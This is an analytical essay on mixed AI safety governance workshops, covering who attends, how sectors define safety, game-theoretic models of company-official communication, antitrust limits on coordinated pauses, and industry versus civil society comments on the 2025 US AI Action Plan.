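# Public and Private Sector Views on AI Safety Governance, and What Mixed Workshops Achieve

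## Who takes part in mixed AI safety workshops and what they are for

On 19 November 2024, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought more than 45 people to San Francisco to discuss how to make openly released AI models safe. They came from big companies such as Meta and Google DeepMind, younger firms such as Mistral and Hugging Face, universities, non-profits and government. The resulting paper, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), contains a research agenda, a map of existing and missing safety tools, and a survey of filters for harmful content.

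The San Francisco meeting was a mixed workshop, which is a structured meeting on AI safety governance for participants from companies and government, and usually academics or civil society too. Governance covers the rules, tests and institutions that shape how companies build and release AI. Civil society means non-profit groups, unions and campaigners outside business and government. A participant's sector is the kind of organisation they come from.

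Governments and companies also talk to each other outside workshops. In a consultation, a government asks for written comments, and the parties do not reply to one another. A summit gathers ministers or heads of government, often with executives, to agree on a public statement. Britain's 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park was a summit, and the UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 was closer to a summit than to a workshop. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026) counts the Geneva dialogue as the first AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies and civil society. A standards committee negotiates the wording of a technical document under formal rules, and everyone has to be able to accept the result. In private lobbying, one company or trade association meets an official without rivals or critics present.

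Some meetings resemble mixed workshops but fall outside the definition. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (Institute for Advanced Study, 2024) records a discussion between US officials and fifteen organisations, none of them a company. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis. Only government policymakers took part. Both are useful for comparison because they show what officials can learn without companies in the room.

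Mixed workshops vary in preparation, format and size. Before the San Francisco meeting, twelve people spent six weeks writing a 40-page background paper, so the day started from a shared text. In May 2026, Sunnylands (2026), a retreat centre in California, and the research institute RAND ran a simulated cyber crisis for officials from six federal agencies, congressional staff, researchers and leaders of AI labs. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, used a more open format in April 2026. The agenda for *Securing AI Systems* (2026) names the speakers, and one panel included a Meta employee, a government standards official and a university professor. The *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) drew nearly 200 people from labs, academia, government and safety groups to a day built around talks. In a group that large, people mostly listen, so the event barely fits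 the definition of a mixed workshop.

Many of these meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, by which participants may report what others said but not who said it. The rule lets an engineer describe a failed safeguard, or an official admit to not understanding one, without being named in the press. Outsiders have to rely on the readout, a summary published by the organisers. Concordia AI (2024), a Beijing-based safety group, summarised a closed workshop of just over 20 people in Singapore without attributing anything to individuals, and warned that participants did not necessarily endorse the whole summary. Readers of such a document usually cannot tell whether a view came from a big company or a small one, or how many people in the room disagreed with it. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026), the readout of a three-day American meeting, relaxes the rule slightly by quoting speakers who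 consented. The quotations make the readout more vivid, but they include only what the speakers agreed to make public.

### What each sector brings and lacks

Large developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have information that nobody else has about what went into a model, how it behaved before release and which safeguards it has. Even well-equipped officials depend on their cooperation. When the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, worked on safeguards with Anthropic and OpenAI, both companies gave it access to non-public tools and safeguard details. The institute called this access necessary for the work.

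At a July 2025 panel, however, the policy scholar Xue Lan spoke of "joint ignorance", meaning that neither regulators nor companies fully understand the risks (Digital Watch, *Laying the foundations for AI governance*, 2025). If Xue is right, a workshop must do more than pass knowledge from companies to officials, because some of the knowledge does not exist yet.

Startups are young, small companies that build AI models or, more often, products on other firms' models. They see what happens when customers use a model, and they know how much work it takes to follow a rule. François and colleagues, who deliberately included people who build products, give an example from medicine, where speech-to-text tools that transcribe consultations have inserted treatments that nobody mentioned. They also explain that safety tools duplicate one another and often do not work together, so a firm has to spend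 development time choosing and connecting them. This work falls mainly on firms that use open models, which anyone can download and run, because most closed models come with built-in content filters.

Artemis Seaford, who worked on safety policy at larger companies before moving to a startup, told the July 2025 panel that companies want clear rules and have difficulty with rules that are unpredictable or differ between jurisdictions. Another panellist, the former Greek prime minister George Papandreou, said that the big technology companies do not like regulation at all. Both may be right, since Seaford was speaking mainly about startups.

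Startups are often left out of these discussions. Sunnylands mentions none in its account of the May 2026 retreat. Participants in the 2024 listening session complained that official discussions leaned too heavily on the practices of companies with one large proprietary model, and asked for smaller firms to be included. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed survey of the science, shows that small firms can be included, at least as reviewers. Its industry reviewers included small companies such as Advai and Harmony Intelligence as well as Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

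Academics can criticise a company's model without risking their employer's sales, but they often cannot examine it properly. François and colleagues describe one obstacle to calculating average precision, a standard measure of how well a filter separates harmful from harmless text across every possible cut-off point. The calculation requires the probability that the filter assigned to each text, but some commercial services return only a verdict. Outsiders can then count the filter's mistakes at the company's chosen setting, but cannot find out whether another setting would have worked better. Participants in the listening session expected that secrecy about how companies develop, train and test models would also limit the quality of the government's own evaluations.

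Governments bring legal authority and information about threats. Britain's AI Security Institute points out that state-backed evaluators can build their knowledge of national security into their tests. Its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Few governments have anything comparable. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that in November 2026 CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Such bodies struggle to recruit partly because of pay. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness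 in the U.S. Government*, federal salaries top out at around $250,000, a fraction of what AI companies offer. The America First Policy Institute is an advocacy group that wants more government capacity, but few dispute the pay gap.

Officials with technical knowledge also rarely have legal authority. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements and helps industry write voluntary standards, but it cannot order a company to do anything. Legislators and regulators can, but most lack laboratories. A workshop whose only officials are technical may therefore produce a good discussion that none of those officials can act on.

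Civil society groups bring knowledge of what people harmed by AI experience. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) reports that, at a cross-sector convention in February 2026, people who work with victims of online abuse said governance meetings seldom include anyone who deals with the consequences of unsafe AI day to day.

These labels describe the role in which people take part better than they describe their backgrounds or interests. The AI Security Institute's chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director also held senior posts in industry or academia. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, among its civil society reviewers. A meeting can also count as mixed when the sectors are unevenly represented. The San Francisco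 proceedings list twenty authors, of whom four gave a company as their affiliation and only one, Audrey Tang of Taiwan, gave a government body.

### What participants mean by "AI safety"

People in these meetings use "AI safety" to mean several things. One is preventing accidents; *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) cites a definition that includes the phrase "unintentional harm to life or critical systems". Another is preventing misuse, which the US government now emphasises. NIST directs CAISI towards "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. A third concerns loss of control, the possibility that an AI system acts in ways its operators can no longer correct or stop. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate section on assessing that risk. For many participants in the February 2026 convention, particularly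 those from the Global South, safety was mainly about rights and about harms already happening, such as discriminatory systems and misinformation.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power treat safety as a matter of the whole system in the place where people use it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) applies this to AI and concludes that even a model with good intentions needs a risk assessment, because it can cause harm in the wrong setting. One participant in the 2024 listening session likewise said that safety is not a property of a model.

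Other groups define AI safety even more broadly. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) covers issues from unreliable algorithms and deepfakes to supply chains and the unequal development of countries. A Chinese-led group wrote it, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several universities.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, convincingly explain why this does not come out as soon as people start talking. They distinguish the definition of AI safety that people would accept if asked from the one they follow in practice. They argue that most AI safety researchers would agree that the field exists to prevent harm from AI, but that many treat work on bias or privacy as marginal and work on future catastrophes as central. Everyone at a workshop will therefore agree with the broad definition when they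 see it.

The disagreement shows when a workshop has to make a specific choice. Suppose the participants agree on little more than the general statement that companies should test models for safety before release. A participant worried about biological weapons wants specialists to probe the model itself, which puts the duty on the large developer. A participant worried about unfair hiring wants the finished product tested on real applicants, which puts much of the duty on whoever sells it, quite possibly a startup. The definition of AI safety also affects who is invited. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that a field's boundaries help decide which researchers count as experts in political discussions, and they want people who study social harms and people who study catastrophic ones to be in the same conversations.

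Organisers have tried to work around the lack of a common definition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), drafted with comments from more than 100 participants at a meeting in April 2025, tries to include everyone's terms and acknowledges that the definitions are not equivalent. At the February 2026 convention, one participant complained of a "tyranny of small differences" among people who share goals but cannot agree on which harms come first. Tewari and Hickok report that the proposed remedy was to stop waiting for a common definition and cooperate on the harms that communities face now. This advice is practical, but it settles the argument about priorities in favour of present harms, so someone who fears loss of control would have reason to object.

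The British and American governments have both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

### Four steps from talk to practice

Organisers and participants credit mixed workshops with quite different kinds of results. It helps to put them in order:

1. Information is exchanged: somebody leaves knowing something that they did not know before.
2. Positions shift: a participant, or the organisation behind that participant, now wants something different.
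3. A text changes: a law, guideline, standard or company policy reads differently.
4. Practice changes: a company or agency does something differently, for example by running a new test or delaying a release.

Evidence that one step happened doesn't show that the next one did. For example, an official can learn exactly how a safeguard works without changing their view of regulation, and a company can sign a new text that describes what it was already doing. The steps can also happen out of order. An engineer who hears about a flaw over lunch may fix it the following week without any change to positions or documents.

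Most published claims concern only the early steps. Sunnylands reports that its guests gained a deeper understanding and new relationships, which belong to the first step. Fathom goes further, describing an exercise about a future in which AI can do every job. The organisers write that participants arrived thinking about unemployment insurance and retraining, and left asking what human work is for. That would be a shift in how people think about the problem, but Fathom does not say how many people changed their minds or give any sign that their organisations changed position.

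François and colleagues write that the research agenda from the San Francisco meeting "informed" relevant parts of the French government's AI summit in February 2025. Checking this would involve comparing a draft of the summit text from before the meeting with the later wording, and finding out who else was asking for the same thing. Even if the agenda clearly influenced the wording, that would not show whether any company went on to build or test a model differently.

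Practices do change when companies and governments work together. The AI Security Institute describes how it and its American counterpart help companies find and fix weaknesses in their systems. But those fixes came from technical testing with privileged access to the models, a much closer arrangement than a few days of discussion.

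## Why talk between companies and officials could help, and how it could fail

When an official asks a company how dangerous its AI model is, the company has a stake in the answer. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave economists a standard way to analyse such conversations. In the paper's model, an expert knows something that a decision-maker needs to know, but would prefer a slightly different decision than the decision-maker would. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the expert can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. The model leaves out much of what happens at a workshop, but it makes definite predictions about when such talk is useful.

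### What an interested expert will reveal

In the usual worked example, the risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the expert knows the number. The official chooses how strict to make a rule on the same scale and wants it to match the risk. The official's loss is the square of the gap between the two, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. The expert's loss is calculated the same way, but the expert wants a rule stricter than the risk by an amount b, the bias. Both sides know b.

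Suppose b is 0.1. If the official believed any number the expert gave, an expert who saw a risk of 0.5 would report 0.6. The official knows this, so they cannot trust exact numbers. Crawford and Sobel proved that the expert can still credibly report which range the risk falls in. With two ranges, the expert says "low" or "high", and the official picks the middle of that range.

The boundary between "low" and "high" must be the risk at which the expert is indifferent between the two reports, which here is 0.3. An expert who sees a risk of exactly 0.3 wants a rule of 0.4. Reporting "low" produces a rule of 0.15 and reporting "high" produces a rule of 0.65, each 0.25 away from what the expert wants. The expert does better reporting "low" below the boundary and "high" above it, so the expert has no reason to lie.

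The same reasoning limits the number of ranges. To keep the expert honest at every boundary, each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b. With N ranges, these extra lengths add up to 2N(N−1)b, which must be less than 1 to leave room on the scale for the lowest range. At b = 0.1, the extra lengths take up 0.4 of the scale with two ranges, but would need 1.2 with three.

Without advice, the official's best choice is 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. With the two ranges it falls to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. A vague report from a biased expert therefore removes more than 60 percent of the loss. The benefit shrinks quickly as the bias grows:

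| Bias (b) | Different reports the expert can credibly make | Official's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, so nothing useful | 0.083 |

These are the best results available. An official may also ignore the expert altogether, who then has no reason to say anything informative.

A company that wants a more lenient rule has the opposite bias to this expert, so the boundary is at 0.7. The official learns little from the company's reassurance, which covers any risk from 0 to 0.7, and more from its warning, which places the risk between 0.7 and 1. If the model is right, officials learn most when a company says something against its own interest.

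Vagueness also hurts the company. The expert's average loss equals the official's plus b², or about 0.041 in this example, compared with 0.01 if the expert could tell the exact truth and be believed. Companies therefore have some reason to want officials to be able to check their claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which experts can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In those models, a company's silence makes officials suspicious, because a company with good test results would show them. The access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave Britain's AI Security Institute has this effect because it lets officials check some of what the companies tell them.

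### Adding a second expert

A workshop includes more than one expert. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. If they are biased in the same direction, it never helps, and the decision-maker does as well by listening only to the less biased one. One round of advice never reveals everything the experts know, but a longer debate that allows rebuttal can.

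Intuitively, when a company understates a risk, a campaigner who wants stricter rules gains by objecting, while a second company that wants lenient rules does not. By this reasoning, twenty companies that all want lighter regulation are no more useful to an official than the most moderate of them alone. Replacing a few of them with people who want stricter rules would help the official more than doubling the number of companies would.

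That is a good argument for mixed workshops, but it depends on what participants want on the question at hand, which their sector only roughly predicts. A startup may oppose compulsory testing because it cannot afford the tests, while a large developer supports it because the startup cannot afford them. Even in provider-only meetings, such as those in Brussels during the drafting of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, participants could have opposing interests on some questions. A university researcher who agrees with the companies adds little of the opposition that the theory requires.

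A more serious problem is that outsiders may not know the facts. Krishna and Morgan assume that both experts do, but a campaigner who has never examined an AI model may know only that its developer has a reason to understate the risk, which the official already knew. Outsiders therefore need access to evidence as well as a place in the discussion. If Xue Lan is right about joint ignorance, the company may not know the facts either, and no arrangement of experts can reveal them.

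The basic model also leaves out repeated meetings. If a company misleads officials at one meeting, they may not believe it at the next, so repetition could make people more honest. But it also makes their statements harder to interpret. Nica's *Essays in organisational economics* analyses two imperfectly informed experts who may be biased in opposite directions and advise over two periods. Either may argue against their own bias, partly to protect their reputation and partly because the other may be misreporting. One may also repeat the other's message to invite a comparison of their reliability. An official who hears a company and its critic agree therefore cannot be sure that both believe what they say.

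### Precautions that no company wants to take alone

Companies also need information about one another. Suppose two rivals are each deciding whether to spend three months on extra safety tests. Each earns 3 if both test and 2 if neither does. A company that tests alone earns 0 because its rival takes the customers.

How much talk can achieve depends on what a company earns by rushing ahead while its rival tests. If it earns 2.5, each company would rather test as long as the other does, so each needs assurance that the other will. If it earns 4, each does better by rushing whatever the other does, and a promise made at a workshop won't change that unless somebody can punish a company for breaking it. Even in the first case, a company that plans to rush would make the same promise as an honest one, because it earns 2.5 if its rival tests and only 2 if both rush. In both cases, it helps if companies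 can check on their rivals.

Anthropic has described its position as one of assurance, saying it expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The company risks little by saying this while nobody expects the condition to be met. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead's explanation is that no lab could be confident the others would follow. That may be right, but labs that did not want to pause would have behaved the same way.

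Competition law limits what companies can do about this among themselves. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", meaning that no justification counts. These include agreements to limit output, and a joint pause appears to be one.

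Safety might not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient where the risk is catastrophic. But a company's lawyers also have to think about years of litigation and triple damages.

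Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself under public pressure, and high if the companies sign an agreement to pause. The risk is somewhere in between if each company contracts separately with a common auditor, because one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's product. But the features that make a pause credible, such as notification, verification and penalties, also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

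Experts disagree about how much useful cooperation the law prevents. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* blames cautious company lawyers and the competition agencies' decision in late 2024 to withdraw their general guidelines on collaboration between rivals. It cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers. Meserole said that members had discussed how to identify distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another, but that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. His testimony is direct evidence, although the Forum's members would benefit from more freedom.

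On the other side, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that three of those members were already sharing information to detect distillation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Their opposition is notable because the Chamber is a business lobby and an exemption would favour business.

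Companies now have a concrete reason to fear litigation. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* reports that four paying users filed a proposed class action in California on 18 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordination on the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver. The complaint's claims are only allegations, but they give a company's lawyers a good reason to keep its engineers quiet when rivals are present.

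In July 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced a bill to protect cooperation on certain severe AI risks, including coordinated delays. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. Just Security supports the bill, and its contributors disclose that their institute advised the sponsors. The bill would also cover smaller developers, which matters because the Frontier Model Forum has no startup members and small firms can least afford a legal review before each conversation.

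Officials can also solve the problem by making precautions compulsory, which companies cannot do. Felstead points out that developers would not be conspiring if they obeyed a law that required them to stop at a given level of capability. At a mixed workshop, companies could explain which precautions they would accept if their rivals had to take them too, and the government could then require those precautions. This is the best reason to invite officials with legal authority, but it is also where the danger of capture is greatest.

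### When collaboration works

Ansell and Gash (2008), in *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice*, reviewed 137 cases of public agencies working with outside groups, many of them American disputes over natural resources. They define collaborative governance as a formal process in which agencies and outside groups deliberate together, aim for consensus, and make or carry out public policy. The definition also requires that agencies start the process and that outsiders share in the decisions. Most mixed AI workshops do not meet it, so the review's findings apply to them only by analogy. A non-profit and a university convened the San Francisco meeting, for instance, and nobody there could decide policy.

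Ansell and Gash describe collaboration as a cycle. People talk face to face, begin to trust one another, commit to the process and come to a shared understanding of the problem. Small early successes, such as establishing the facts together, strengthen that trust and start the cycle again. Face-to-face talk is necessary but not enough, since it can also confirm people's worst opinions of each other.

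A group that can get what it wants from a court or a friendly legislator has little reason to compromise in talks. In a Nevada dispute over a threatened tortoise, talks succeeded after a court closed off one alternative by refusing to overturn the animal's emergency listing as an endangered species. Ansell and Gash conclude that where alternatives exist, collaboration works only if the parties feel highly dependent on one another. If they depend on one another because the forum is their only option, its sponsors have to persuade courts, legislators and executives to respect the outcome. Large AI developers have many other options, including private meetings with ministers, but the threat of regulation can make a forum more attractive to them.

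Past hostility makes failure likely unless the parties depend heavily on one another or somebody works to repair trust. Ansell and Gash advise that sponsors who cannot spare the time to repair trust, or who cannot expect small early successes, should probably not start. A neutral mediator suits a conflict between parties of roughly equal power, but a respected leader from among the participants is more likely to succeed when power is unequal. Participants need to be committed to the process even when the law requires them to attend. Talks of this kind suit problems that require continuing cooperation. By these standards, a single day of discussion between AI companies and their critics looks unlikely to be worth the effort, and a series of meetings on one practical problem looks more promising.

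The evidence for these conditions is weaker than one would expect from the number of cases. Ansell and Gash first tried to compare the cases statistically, but gave up because the original studies used inconsistent terms and left out too much information. Very few studies had measured the effects on policy. They usually counted a case as a success if participants had negotiated in good faith, reached agreement or liked the process. This is mostly evidence about the first two of the four steps from talk to practice.

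### Capture, unequal resources and delay

Regulatory capture occurs when public rules come to serve the interests of the firms they govern. The cheap-talk model does not produce it. In the worked example, the official imposes a rule of 0.15 in 30 percent of cases and 0.65 in the rest, so the average rule is 0.5, the same as the average risk. The expert's bias makes the rule less precise but does not shift its average, because the official knows what the expert wants and allows for it. Capture requires the official to misjudge what the company wants or come to want it too.

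Both can happen gradually. Officials who depend on companies for information begin to describe the problem in the companies' terms, and they hear more often from firms with a lot at stake than from members of the public, who each have only a little. AI policy specialists have described similar processes in interviews. Ansell and Gash cite the Ontario government's attempt to make policy on job training and workplace safety collaboratively, which failed because firms could reach senior officials through informal channels. Groups are also harder to represent when their members are scattered and the harm is far in the future, as is true of most people an AI accident might hurt.

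Capture can produce stricter rules as well as weaker ones. A large developer may support an expensive requirement that startups cannot meet. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* expresses this suspicion in its headline, where a "moat" is a barrier that protects established firms from newcomers. A requirement may be necessary even if the suspicion is correct, so officials would have to ask whether a cheaper test would reduce the risk just as much. A startup taking part in the talks would have good reason to suggest one.

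Defenders of mixed workshops can reply that companies will talk to officials anyway, and had better do so in front of their critics. This is persuasive if the workshop replaces private lobbying, but in Ontario companies could still lobby officials privately. Transparency also helps by reassuring people that the meeting is not a cover for private deals. It is in tension with the Chatham House Rule, but organisers could publish the list of participants and each company's written position without attributing remarks made in the discussion.

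Unequal resources would be a problem even if no official could be corrupted. Ansell and Gash describe groups that have no organisation to represent them, lack the technical knowledge to follow the discussion, or cannot spare the time. A startup may well have the knowledge but no employee to spare. Organisers can pay for people's time, provide technical help and seek out those who would not otherwise come. Ansell and Gash cite a study of the electricity industry, which found that collaboration required including small firms and public power organisations that older arrangements had left out. Such help also has risks. An agency may win over the groups it supports, and a convener who helps the weaker side may no longer seem neutral.

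Some participants may simply want to delay regulation. A company that expects a stricter rule gains from every month of talks, and a requirement for consensus lets it hold out until only the weakest proposal is left. Delay matters because AI is advancing quickly. Felstead cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a year of talks. Deadlines would limit delay, but they can also cut off useful discussion and weaken the incentive to cooperate over the long term. It would be better for the government to announce a rule that will take effect if the talks fail, so that companies no longer benefit from delay. This works only if companies believe the threat, and a purely technical body such as CAISI cannot make one.

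Some companies may attend to improve their image. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. Attendance cannot settle such doubts, because an insincere company can attend about as easily as a sincere one. Officials learn more by asking for something an insincere company would be reluctant to give, such as access for outside testers or the results of failed tests. Even a company that came only for its image may make a public promise, and outsiders can later check whether the company kept it.

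## What each sector asks of government in writing

A consultation puts an organisation's position on record under its own name, which a meeting under the Chatham House Rule does not. One of the largest recent consultations on AI took place in the United States in early 2025, after President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan within 180 days. On 6 February, the White House science office asked the public what the plan should contain. Comments closed on 15 March, the office published 10,068 of them in April, and the plan came out on 23 July.

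The wording of the call for comments probably influenced the answers. NITRD, the federal office that helped run the consultation, said the plan was meant to sustain America's "AI dominance" and keep unnecessary burdens off private companies. Anyone hoping to influence the plan had a reason to adopt that language, so a comment that praises American leadership is weak evidence of its author's priorities.

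### Who wrote the 10,068 comments

The most detailed study comes from Harvard. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 submissions closely and had a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, sort the whole set. (Carvão is a former IBM executive who now invests in startups.) The model assigned each commenter to a group and gave each comment a first and a second label from six "worldviews":

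- Accelerationists want fast development and little regulation.
- Responsible AI advocates want fairness, transparency and accountability.
- Open AI innovators want openly released models and shared data.
- Safety advocates want to reduce long-term and catastrophic risks.
- Supporters of public interest AI put rights, equity and public welfare first.
- National security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset in a contest between countries.

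The researchers discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. That left 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech", which included venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". Each of these 9,583 comments had two labels, except for 463 in the civil society group that had no valid second label, which made 18,703 labels in total. Those 463 were mostly short and hostile, and many described training AI on creative work as theft.

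"Civil society" here includes not only non-profits, unions and campaigners but also private individuals, universities, governments, the media, all trade associations, and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) attributes 9,313 of the 10,068 comments to individuals. Even if all the comments the Harvard team discarded came from individuals, individuals would still make up about 95 percent of its civil society group. According to IFP, about 95 percent of individual comments concerned copyright, often its effect on artists.

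Any worldview percentage for this group therefore describes mainly people who object to AI companies using creative work. The model was also instructed to prefer the public interest label for comments about rights, consent or creative access, so an illustrator's complaint about copying is in the same category as a civil rights group's demand for bias audits. The Big Tech percentages come from only 16 comments with two labels each, so changing one of those 32 labels moves a share by about three percentage points.

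The labels are also uncertain. In an initial comparison, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the type of institution about 99 percent of the time and on worldview about 85 percent of the time. Two models can agree and both be wrong, and the paper reports no similar comparison with human readers. The researchers then refined the instructions and corrected a few errors by hand, including a Microsoft engineer's personal comment that the model had counted as Microsoft's. The categories still overlapped. The instructions listed "compete with China" as typical accelerationist language but told the model to label comments about American leadership in international competition as hawkish. Given how the government had phrased its call, many companies' comments would fit both.

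The two teams also disagreed about which comments were substantive. IFP, which also used AI to process the comments, judged more than 90 percent of the individual ones, over 8,000, to be extremely short and non-substantive. The Harvard team excluded 485 comments. The consultation therefore looks like a very large expression of public opinion under the Harvard team's threshold, but like a set of policy proposals from about 700 organisations under IFP's.

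The 45 close readings are better evidence of what organisations wanted, because readers can check the quoted passages against the published comments. They cover 16 large technology companies, five smaller ones, four venture capital organisations, six industry associations, three companies from other industries, and eleven universities, advocacy groups, professional bodies and think tanks. The researchers chose these 45, so the readings illustrate the range of positions but don't show how common each one was.

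### How companies differ from one another

Nearly all the technology companies wanted the United States to lead in AI, and most wanted more investment in energy and data centres. They differed over how much government oversight should come with it.

Carvão and colleagues found that older suppliers of business technology took more moderate positions than OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft argued that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and asked the government to fund NIST, the standards agency, properly. IBM wanted separate obligations for companies that develop AI and companies that deploy it, and favoured voluntary impact assessments over compulsory outside audits. These firms sell to banks, hospitals and government departments, whose managers need to justify their purchases, so a respected standard helps sales. The standard would be voluntary, so it would also cost the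 firms less than a law.

OpenAI warned against "layers of laws and bureaucracy", Meta condemned the complexity of state regulation, and Amazon concentrated on permits and electricity. The Harvard study classes all three as mainly accelerationist. IFP's analysis similarly found that developers of the most advanced models tended to focus on infrastructure, deregulation and engagement abroad while avoiding ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

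Anthropic does not fit that average. It wrote that if there is evidence of critical national security risks from AI, the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test for them. This was narrower than a general call for mandatory testing, since it covered only national security and depended on evidence. The requirement would also have applied to Anthropic's rivals, which helps a company that already intends to run such tests. Anthropic also wanted to keep the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, and to tighten security at the leading labs. The only other company the Harvard study names as a safety advocate is Intel, largely for promoting hardware security features of a kind that Intel sells.

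The companies also disagreed about open models. Meta opposed export controls on them and argued that American open models spread American technical standards. IBM argued that outside scrutiny makes flaws easier to find and fix. Anthropic wanted export restrictions on certain model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models a false one. Each position suited the company's business. Meta was giving its models away at the time, and Anthropic was selling access to closed ones.

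The close readings contain little from startups. The five "Small Tech" companies (Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, ServiceNow, Snowflake and Workday) are publicly traded firms with thousands of employees. Workday and ServiceNow supported NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, much as Microsoft and IBM did. Investors, who spoke for younger companies, were the most hostile to regulation. True Ventures called algorithmic impact assessments a "gut punch to startups" and opposed making developers pay for harm their products cause downstream. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to punish people who misuse AI and to avoid rules based on speculative fears. Together, these proposals would put little legal pressure on developers before they release a model or after someone misuses it.

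Other investors asked for both deregulation and public money. The General Catalyst Institute wanted AI centres of excellence and training through community colleges. The National Venture Capital Association wanted to keep federal grants that let startups experiment without giving up shares.

Investors know what compliance costs a small firm. They also profit when their companies grow quickly, and they rarely bear the losses when a product injures someone. A startup that sells to hospitals may prefer one clear rule to none, which is a reason to survey startups directly. The industry associations sounded more like established technology companies than like the venture capitalists.

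### Where industry and civil society part

The sharpest dispute was over federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Google wanted to preempt state laws affecting the most advanced models. Meta complained of an "unworkable regulatory environment", and True Ventures feared a "50-state AI regulatory morass". Small companies have a real grievance, since they may need legal advice on dozens of laws before they can sell one product nationally. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that state legislatures had begun to address fairness while companies were asking Washington to override them.

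A national law that replaced the state laws could protect people better than a patchwork if it were strict, but it could remove the only protection they have if it were weak. Most of the companies in the close readings wanted the national framework to be light or voluntary, so civil society groups had good reason to treat preemption as deregulation.

The two sides also meant different things by safety. Companies mostly described it as a technical property that engineers can test and standards bodies can define. Carvão and colleagues found that industry comments rarely mentioned discrimination. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American rights groups, wrote about wrongful arrests, refused loans and worse health care, and wanted legally enforceable bias audits. A policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, wanted records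 that let overseers trace how a system reached its result. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted agencies to invite public comment before they buy AI systems.

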